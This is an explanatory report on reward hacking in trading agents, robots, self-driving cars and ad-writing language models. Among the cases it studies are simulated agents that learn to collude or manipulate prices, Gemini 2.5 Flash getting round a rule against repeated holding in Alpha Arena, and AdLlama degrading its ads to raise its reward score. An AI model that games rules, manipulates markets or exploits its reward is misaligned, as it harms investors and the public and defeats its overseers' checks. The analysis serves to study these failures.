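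Where prices were too noisy, collusion usually arose from a mistake in learning. Suppose an agent's rival is holding back, so that trading heavily would earn 10 on average and holding back would earn 8. The agent's estimates are correct, and each new result counts for a tenth of the updated estimate. If a heavy trade then loses 20, the estimate for heavy trading falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. That is below 8, so the agent stops trading heavily and rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the trade had earned 40 instead, the estimate would have risen to 13, but the agent would have kept trading heavily and the estimate would have drifted back to 10. Unlucky results therefore distort the estimate for longer than lucky ones. When all the agents make this mistake, they all hold back and all profit from it.

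Dou and colleagues use the term collusion through "artificial intelligence" for the price mechanism and collusion through "artificial stupidity" for the learning mistake. Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price) and left prices further from the assets' true values.

The columnist Aaron Brown rejected the word collusion in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" His objection to the word is fair, particularly for the learning mistake, since an agent that underrates one of its options is hardly conspiring with anyone. The distinction also matters in law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent and would find neither. But an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether the other side conspired or made a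 mistake.

Whether this is reward hacking depends on whose objective counts, as it does for feeds. The agents' owners wanted profit and got it. If the true objective is a market with fair prices, the price mechanism meets all three parts of the test, because profit rose and the market got worse as a result. The learning mistake is a stranger case because each agent gives up the extra 2 it could earn by trading heavily, and so does badly by its own measure. Profits are high only because its rivals do badly too.

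All of these results come from simulations in which a few simple agents faced the same rivals for a very long time. In real markets, funds change their programs and competitors come and go. The simulated collusion also weakened as the number of informed traders grew. The experiments show that agents trained for profit can learn to collude, but not whether any have done so on a real exchange.

### An agent that learned to push the price

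Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested whether an agent would find an illegal strategy that its builder had never suggested. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, whose orders depended on the asset's underlying value, recent price trends and chance. At each of 800 steps, the agent could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm generated 10,000 sequences of these choices, kept the most profitable, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

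In the winning sequence, the agent bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Other traders saw the price rising and bought too, so the price kept rising after the agent slowed its own buying. The agent then sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta calls this "nothing but market manipulation".

He also ran the same search with prices fixed in advance, so the agent's orders could not affect them. Developers usually test strategies on past data this way, which is called *backtesting*. Here the agent bought when the price was below the underlying value. It could not discover manipulation because its trades never moved prices. An agent trained only on historical prices is therefore less likely to learn to manipulate a market, though it could still learn once it started training on its own live trades. The simulator that Spooner and colleagues used also leaves out the effect of the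 agent's orders on prices. They considered this harmless because their agent's orders were small.

Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, so it shows that manipulation can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. The simulated market was also easy to manipulate, because the weight traders gave to recent trends could be up to 100 times the weight they gave to underlying value. Every candidate sequence faced the same traders making the same random choices, so the winner was tailored to one particular history, whereas a real manipulator doesn't know in advance how others will react.

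Judged by the public's objective, this is the clearest case of reward hacking in the trading research. The search raised profit by deceiving other traders, and the reward had no term for deception. Mizuta adds that, according to one legal scholar, a builder who never intended manipulation might escape liability for it under US rules.

### Six language models with $10,000 each

Language models are harder to test on past prices because their training data already covers what happened in periods such as March 2020. This is one reason live contests have recently become popular. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies in real markets without human help. They traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that let a trader bet far more than the money in their account on a price rising or falling.

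According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's only goal was to maximise profit and loss. Every two or three minutes, it received market data and the state of its account and replied with an order. Nof1 also showed the models their Sharpe ratio to discourage recklessness, although the ratio does not depend on the size of the stake.

Four of the six models lost money. Nof1's essay appeared before the contest ended, so it doesn't include final balances, and news outlets report different figures for the losers. The table compares figures from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* with those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

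| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that the organisers announced a gain of 22.3 percent for Qwen and a loss of more than 62 percent for GPT-5. This fits Protos' figures better than ForkLog's, which imply a 59 percent loss for GPT-5. By either outlet's figures, the six accounts together lost between 28 and 30 percent in just over two weeks.

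Protos reports that the winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both doubled their money by 27 October. If so, they also had heavy losses in the last week, about 39 percent of the account for Qwen and almost half for DeepSeek, which most owners would find alarming.

Nof1 published one trade in full. On 19 October Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000, or six and a half times its account balance. It planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. Bitcoin reached $111,000 within sixteen hours, and the trade gained about $1,840 before fees. The account was up 23 percent shortly before the sale but down at least 30 percent two weeks later.

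### Bad goal or bad trading?

In Alpha Arena, models told to maximise profit borrowed heavily and lost most of their money, which resembles the all-in bet. The contest meets the first part of the test for reward hacking, because profit is a quantity that anyone can state. The second part is harder to meet because profit fell, so the case would count only if the models' bets had been good ones on average.

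The results suggest that they weren't. The all-in bet has an average far above its median and above the starting sum. In Alpha Arena, by Protos' figures, the average account ended at about $7,200 and the median at about $6,200, both well below the $10,000 each model would have kept by not trading. Six accounts trading the same six coins over the same two weeks are weak evidence, but they suggest poor trading.

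Claude's bitcoin trade stood to gain $2,974 per bitcoin or lose $1,665, so it needed to succeed at least 36 percent of the time to break even. Protos reports that only 25 to 30 percent of each model's trades made money. Targets varied between trades, but at a success rate of 30 percent, a trade like this one would lose about $170 on average before fees. An agent that maximized only expected profit and estimated these odds accurately would have stayed out of the market, as Nand and Guney's agent seems to have done.

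The size of the bets didn't explain who lost either. All six models had the same goal, but in trial runs Qwen, the winner, often took positions several times as large as those of GPT-5, which came last.

However, Nof1's design did push the models towards large bets. In early runs they traded too often, and fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 responded by encouraging fewer, larger positions and introducing borrowing. This was meant to reduce fees, but it also made every misjudgement more expensive. Even then, fees took $1,331 of Gemini's account, nearly a quarter of its loss. The instructions on how to trade were therefore partly to blame, though the goal they set was not.

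The contest produced one small case of a model gaming a rule. In a trial version, Nof1 barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then issued an order to set a new trading plan, gave a bland justification, and went back to holding. This followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose. Holding may have been the right decision, however, in which case the rule was a bad one.

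Later contests had similar results. Bloomberg reported in May 2026, in an article republished by ThinkAdvisor, that Nof1 had run eight models through four two-week competitions trading US technology shares. The models lost about a third of their money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. The blog Flat Circle tracked eleven such contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

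*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), a press release from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reports milder results. Ten models, each given $100,000, traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks from April 2026. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek, but the press release also credits Kimi with the strongest return, so it is unclear which model did best. DeepSeek and Gemini borrowed relatively heavily and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and finished near where it started. The researchers prescribed no strategy, so these differences in risk-taking came from the models.

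No contest had trained its models on trading profit; the models were only instructed to pursue it. To separate a bad goal from bad trading, an organiser would need to run many copies of one model with different instructions, such as "maximise profit" and "maximise long-run growth and never risk more than a tenth of the account". If the copies told to maximise profit had a higher average return but a lower median return than the others, the goal would be at fault. Nof1 told ForkLog that it plans to test several prompts in parallel, which would be a start. The models in these contests are already out of date, so their lack of skill is a poor guide to how current models would act on the same goal.

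### Knight Capital and the flash crash

Two famous older disasters often come up in discussions of automated trading and misplaced goals, but neither came from a learned reward.

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, explained the cause in an order the following year. Knight had been installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that still switched on an old function on the missed server. Knight had stopped using that function years before. It was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count, so it continued sending them. Knight made around four million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff then removed the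 new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there as well.

The Knight case was a software fault made worse by missing safeguards. The program wasn't optimising anything, so the case doesn't meet the first two parts of the test. It meets only the third, because the program's owner was harmed.

It is less clear whether the flash crash of 6 May 2010 counts as reward hacking. US share indices, already down that day, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the regulator of futures markets traced the start to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold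 them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

The flash crash involved a proxy that failed. Trading volume usually indicates how much selling a market can absorb, but that afternoon much of it came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program's rule also ignored price, which had serious consequences. But the program followed a fixed rule that people had chosen, keeping its sales to 9 percent of volume, and didn't optimise for volume or anything else. If a learning algorithm had arrived at that rule because it scored well on past orders, the flash crash would be a good example of reward hacking.

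The causes of the crash are also in dispute. The exchange's owner argued that the order was a small part of the day's trading. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had misused the market by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

### What banks and funds have disclosed

Some financial firms use reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues mention an SEC-approved Nasdaq order type that relies on it, and say that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI for trading. In 2017, JPMorgan introduced LOXM, a learning program for share orders in Europe, and Royal Bank of Canada launched a learning program called Aiden in 2020. JPMorgan's researchers have also published work on market makers that learn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori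 and colleagues (2019) trained one in a simulation and tested rewards that made it averse to risk. The paper shows the bank's interest in the method but doesn't establish that the bank used it in real trading.

LOXM and Aiden carry out clients' orders. The client decides how many shares to buy or sell, and the program is meant to get a good price. It can't stake the firm's whole capital or borrow to bet more, which rules out most of the ruinous bets described in the previous section.

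An order program could still game its reward in a smaller way. Clients often compare the price they got with the volume-weighted average price of all trades over the same period. Suppose a client wants to sell 10,000 shares priced at $100, and the program sells them all in a minute when nobody else is trading. The price falls, and the shares sell for $97 on average. Since these are the only trades in that minute, the market average is also $97. The program matches its benchmark, even though the client gets $30,000 less than the shares would have brought at the starting price. Traders have long known about this weakness, and a competent bank would guard against it by also comparing the result with the starting price.

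Bloomberg found that firms still keep a "human in the loop" for decisions about what to bet on when real money is at stake. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, who would benefit from saying otherwise, told Bloomberg that language models can't make money without elaborate supporting software.

Many publicly known trading losses came from software faults or bad judgement, but the usual examples include no catastrophe that anyone has traced to a trading agent with a misspecified reward. This is limited reassurance, because a fund whose agent lost several million dollars before hitting a limit would have good reason to keep quiet, and outsiders who saw the loss would rarely know what the agent's reward had been. Firms are just as secretive about success. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has predicted that when language models start to trade well, "you will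 not hear about it for a while."

A list of losses would also miss the harms that the simulations found. Agents that collude or manipulate prices make money for their owners, so their firms would have little reason to investigate. In the market, prices would respond less to news and shares would cost more to trade, but both can have many other causes. To find out whether learning agents were responsible, a regulator would have to examine the agents' rewards and trading records, which firms don't publish.

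## Why does a robot rewarded only for finishing its task run into things?

Unlike a trading agent, whose losses reduce the number it is maximising, a robot can knock over a lamp without affecting its reward. If the reward is sparse, the robot gets 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, whatever happens along the way.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from the kitchen to a desk. On one run it steers around a lamp, and on another it knocks the lamp over. The cup arrives both times, so both runs score 1, and trial-and-error learning doesn't favour the careful one. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for robot arms, calls this kind of reward "blind within an outcome", because all successes score alike and so do all failures. A robot that drops the cup an inch short of the desk gets the same 0 as one that smashes it into a wall.

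Collisions affect a sparse reward only if they stop or delay the robot. The robot therefore has some incentive to avoid the worst accidents, but most training methods also give it an incentive to finish quickly.

### Two routes to the goal

The reason to hurry is the discount factor, which shrinks the reward a little for each step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the robot can take either of two routes. The short one takes 40 steps and has a 5 percent chance of a crash that ends the attempt. The long one takes 60 steps and is perfectly safe. Their values are

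Short route: 0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.636

Long route: 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.547

so the robot takes the risk. It would keep doing so until the chance of a crash reached 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The table shows how strongly this depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Value of short route | Value of long route | Highest crash risk the robot accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 88% |
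| 0.99 | 0.636 | 0.547 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 0.913 | 0.942 | 2% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0% |

Engineers rarely choose the discount factor with crashes in mind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, observe that discounting is standard practice because it helps deep learning methods work, although researchers generally consider it wrong to use it in defining a task with a clear end. The length of a step matters too. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, 20 steps last two seconds, and a factor of 0.99 leads it to accept an 18 percent chance of a crash to arrive two seconds earlier, which its owner would probably not agree to.

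The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty, P, for crashing. If the crash comes at step 20, halfway along the short route, the robot switches to the long route when

0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ − 0.05 × 0.99²⁰ × P < 0.99⁶⁰

which means that P must exceed about 2.2.

A penalty of 2.2 treats a crash as roughly as bad as losing two deliveries. That may be right for a scratched bumper, but it is far too low for a broken wrist. It would also no longer keep the robot off the short route if that route became a little safer. With a 1 percent chance of a crash, P would have to exceed 14. An owner who thinks one crash is as bad as a thousand lost deliveries should set P at 1,000, and the robot would then take the short route only if the risk were below about 1 in 6,700. Designers can also impose hard limits on speed or force, which a later section compares with penalties.

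So far a crash has ended the attempt, but the robot might instead hit something on the short route and carry on. If the collision causes no delay, the short route is worth 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.669, even if the robot hits something on every trip. If each collision adds five steps, the value falls to 0.636, which is still higher than the long route's. With no penalty for collisions, the short route remains the better choice even when a collision is certain, as long as it adds fewer than 20 steps. A sparse reward therefore protects the robot better than whatever it hits, since a heavy machine can often keep going after a collision that breaks a lamp or bruises a child.

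### Why not reward progress instead?

A sparse reward gives an untrained robot very little to learn from. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Shaped rewards for progress solve this problem, but learning algorithms exploit them as well.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider first to balance a bicycle and then to steer it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the rider learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. For example, the reward might be one point for each metre closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away would then earn 100 points. Riding in a circle 20 metres across would earn 20 points a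 lap, so after six laps the rider would have 120 points, more than it would earn by riding straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to a single cause and described a form of shaping that avoids them. The designer first assigns every situation a number called its *potential*, Φ. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* give the formula for the added reward when the agent moves from situation s to situation s′:

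F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the bicycle gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses one for each metre it moves away, so a complete lap earns nothing.

With discounting, the terms cancel in a similar way. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step's bonus is discounted by one more step, to γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer gives every possible ending a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

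*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless. Wiewiora (2011) later showed that, for several learning algorithms, shaping that meets the condition has the same effect as changing the initial guesses about each action's value. Good guesses speed up learning, and the learner eventually corrects bad ones through experience.

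This guarantee doesn't make the robot safer. If the starting point has a potential of −0.5, shaping raises the value of the short route to 1.136 and the long route to 1.047, so the robot still takes the short one. The method preserves whatever policy was best under the original reward, so if that policy knocks over lamps, the best policy under the shaped reward will too.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot learning has used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 used bonuses for approved behaviour, such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. One team acknowledged that its simulated cars took poor lines through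 corners partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

Engineers therefore have a reasonable case for sparse rewards. A reward for success is easy to check, carries over from one task to another, and can't be collected by riding in circles. Its main fault is that it leaves out other things that matter, such as avoiding collisions.

### Collisions during learning

A robot that learns by trial and error will hit things while it learns, whatever its reward, because it has to try actions before it knows their results. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) made their robot arms' choices more random than usual during training so that the arms would discover new ways of doing a task. They trained the arms entirely in simulation, where dropping a bottle does no damage. In tests, the arms always took the action their model gave the highest probability.

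Collisions by a finished policy are better evidence of a bad reward, but they can also result from too little training or from conditions the robot has never met. To tell whether the reward is at fault, Knox and colleagues suggest taking the record of a run that went badly, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the scores of the two versions. Suppose a robot saves 20 steps by knocking over a lamp instead of going around it. That run scores 0.669 and the version with the detour scores 0.547, so the reward encouraged the collision. If a robot crashes on the longer route and has to stop, removing the crash raises the score from 0 to 0.547. The reward discouraged this collision, so something else caused it.

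When a robot risks a crash to take a shorter route, comparing the score of a crash with that of the same trip without one can mislead the engineer. A crash that ends the attempt scores 0, less than the crash-free trip, but the reward is still to blame because it made the risk worthwhile. The engineer has to compare the average score of each route instead.

A strong penalty can also stop a robot from learning, which gives designers a reason to weaken it. Suppose an untrained robot crashes on half of its attempts at the short route, and the penalty is 2.2. Its average score is about −0.57, while standing still scores 0, so it may learn never to move. A designer can avoid this by lowering the penalty, but the finished robot then has a reward that penalizes crashes too lightly. Knox and colleagues reply that how bad a crash is doesn't depend on how well the robot drives. They suggest starting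 with a policy that is already reasonably good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### How many crashes would published driving rewards accept?

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the 19 driving papers in detail, and nine gave enough information to calculate how different behaviors would score under the paper's reward function. They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, the outcome anyone would prefer.

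Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 3 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the 0 it would score by staying parked. Seven of the nine published rewards have the same flaw.

A reward can pass this check and still score a car that crashes far too often above a parked one. For each reward, Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher. Suppose the penalty in the example rises to 10. A crash halfway now scores −5 and a completed trip scores 10, so one completed trip offsets two crashes. Those three trips cover 20 kilometres, or one crash every 10 kilometres. For this simple reward, the break-even distance per crash in kilometres always equals the penalty in points. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres would need a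 penalty of a million points.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers are estimated to.

That estimate is rough, since it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. More importantly, the audit measures what driving a reward permits, not how the trained cars drove. A car can learn to drive more safely than its reward requires if crashing also loses it the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

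All eight teams that described how they designed these rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car behaved acceptably. This probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes like the circling bicycle. But a reward tuned for one learning algorithm in one simulator may have different effects with another algorithm or simulator. The designer may also train the final car for much longer than the trial versions, which gives it more time to find a flaw in the reward.

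Knox and colleagues also warn against leaving terms out of the reward. For example, a car rewarded for progress without regard for its passengers can learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

The nine published rewards meet the first part of the test for reward hacking, because the papers state what the cars were maximising. Seven of them also meet part of the second, since they score a crash above staying parked. They don't meet the third, because the cars drove in research settings and the audit identifies no one they harmed. The audit is from 2021 and covers academic work, so it can't show the rewards that driverless-car companies use today.

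### Robot arms trained on success alone

More recent evidence comes from *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers usually train them first to imitate human demonstrations. Li and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Their method has the robot attempt the same task eight times and compares each result with the average. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including any that knocked something over.

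If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average, and the robot learns nothing. Li and colleagues tested this on five tasks. Robots that had seen no demonstrations succeeded 0 percent of the time both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, the success rate rose from 7.3 to 25.4 percent, and with 1,000 it rose from 28.2 to 50.4 percent.

The same thing happens if all eight attempts succeed. A robot that always reaches the goal but knocks over the lamp every time gets no signal from this method to do better. *Prism-GRPO* tries to fix this by using how the robot moved to rank attempts that had the same outcome. It is meant for tasks in which better movement also helps the robot succeed, so it is less useful when being careful takes longer.

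The simple reward worked very well as measured by success rate. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, it raised the average rate from 91 to 99.1 percent, and from 48.9 to 96.9 percent with only one demonstration per task. Li and colleagues also tried four tasks on real robot arms, where the rate rose from 17.5 to 38.5 percent.

The arms also learned to push objects into place, which nobody had demonstrated. In one simulated task, the robot had to place a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, lifting it across and putting it down, but after reinforcement learning the arm pushed the can instead. It did the same when it had to place one object to the right of another. Li and colleagues named this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and explained that a successful push earns the same reward as a successful grasp.

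Li and colleagues present pushcut as a welcome discovery, and on these tasks it probably was, because the can ended up in the right place. It meets the first two parts of the test but not the third, because nothing suggests that pushing did any harm. But the reward would have been the same if the can had scratched the table or knocked a wine glass off the edge, as long as the simulator still counted the task as a success. People who grasp and lift a can also avoid most obstacles, so copying them taught the robot some caution that the reward didn't require. Many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues removed that penalty to encourage exploration, which also removed one of the few things that might have preserved that caution.

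The real-world tests can't show whether the arms became more likely to hit things. The tests took place on clean tabletops with little to run into, and measured success but not collisions. An experimenter could easily test this by adding fragile objects to the table and counting how many the arm breaks before and after reinforcement learning.

Training of this kind can also make robots faster. *VLA-RL* (2025), which used a learned measure of progress as well as success, found that attempts became steadily shorter during training and calls this greater efficiency. That may well be right, since early attempts include a lot of fumbling. But a robot can also save steps by passing closer to obstacles, and the length of an attempt doesn't show which happened.

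Other developers use a mixture of rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives a robot 0.2 for grasping an object and 1 for placing it. The researchers call this reward sparse, and used it for one model and a denser reward for another. The 0.2 would make pushing less attractive, because a push earns 1 and a grasp followed by a placement earns 1.2. The robot must also receive the 0.2 only once. If it received 0.2 for every grasp, it could pick up and drop the object seven times and earn 1.4, much as the cyclist did by riding in circles.

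### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

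The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

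With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Uber called this delay *action suppression*. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

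After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. In that situation it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. It hit her at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, braking at the limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have brought the speed below 20 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo built into the car.

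Uber was relying on the operator, who had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

False alarms are a problem because a car that stops suddenly for no reason risks being hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though NTSB's account doesn't link those collisions to needless braking. Suppose a fleet's software raises 1,000 emergency alarms, of which 999 are false. A one-second delay can prevent most of the 999 needless stops, but it also delays the one necessary stop. A team that counted only needless stops would judge the change a great success, but whether it is one depends on how bad a late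 reaction is and whether the operator is watching the road.

This wasn't reward hacking by the three-part test. Uber's engineers wrote the delay as a fixed rule, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that a learning algorithm found it by maximising a score. Long before the delay began, the software had also failed to detect that someone was crossing. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and steady braking from there at 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half its limit, would have stopped it in time.

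One could fairly criticise Uber for maximising smooth driving at the expense of safety, and its decision did leave out a term. But people made that decision and could reverse it. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

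### Waymo's freeway suspension

The taxi company Waymo had a good safety record when California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. One had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted them in California once that year after earlier safety problems. Its cars could still use ordinary streets (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

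Two months earlier, Waymo had reported that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

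Waymo has an interest in such figures, but independent research also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction varied widely by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles to 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

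The safety record and the ban are compatible. An average over all roads can hide a serious problem in one unusual setting, such as a freeway lane closed for repairs. Crashes per mile is also only a proxy for safety, and it omits near misses. According to Sataua, Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not change its crash rate, even if a road worker had to jump out of the way.

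Whether the freeway incidents were reward hacking depends on why the software favoured passing the patrol vehicle. If it detected that the patrol vehicle was holding back traffic, but still scored passing higher because the passenger would arrive sooner, then Waymo's reward undervalues obeying the police and the case meets the first two parts of the test. The third part depends on whether danger without injury counts as harm, and the state's finding of an imminent hazard suggests that it should. If the software classified the patrol vehicle as an ordinary slow car, the incidents were mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, like a car driving into a flood because it has never encountered one.

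The second explanation seems more likely, since construction zones and rolling police roadblocks are rare and vary widely, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it. Waymo could test this by replaying the incident with the patrol vehicle correctly labelled. If the car then stayed behind the vehicle, the fault was in perception, and if it still tried to pass, the fault was in the score.

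## What happens when a language model is trained on clicks, ratings or sales?

A language model trained on clicks has many more ways to raise its reward than a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. The model can write new text to attract clicks, while the feed can choose only among posts that people have already written. Meta has trained a model on clicks to write advertisements, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on its users' ratings.

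### How past clicks become a reward for text

When an advertiser writes an ad for Facebook, Meta's software can suggest reworded versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. The first language model behind this feature learned to imitate a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its successor, AdLlama, to write ads that more people would click on.

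Training requires a score for every draft, and Meta couldn't show each one to thousands of users and wait for clicks. The researchers built a *reward model*, a second model that estimates how well an ad will do from its text alone. Its data came from an older tool that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so any difference in click rate came from the wording or from luck. The researchers kept texts with at least 2,000 views and arranged them into about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click rate as better.

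The reward model gives each text a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. On new pairs, the trained reward model predicted the winner about 57 percent of the time.

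That is not much better than guessing, but some of the recorded winners won only by chance. If two texts each have a true click rate of 3 percent and get 2,000 views, their measured rates will typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points, and no model could predict which would be higher.

AdLlama then wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring wording more likely. The researchers subtracted points when the writing drifted too far from the earlier model's. They also subtracted points for length, because training otherwise tended to produce long-winded ads.

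Even with these penalties, the researchers saw reward hacking. The score kept rising, but after a certain amount of training the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used some human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version of the language model from before the decline.

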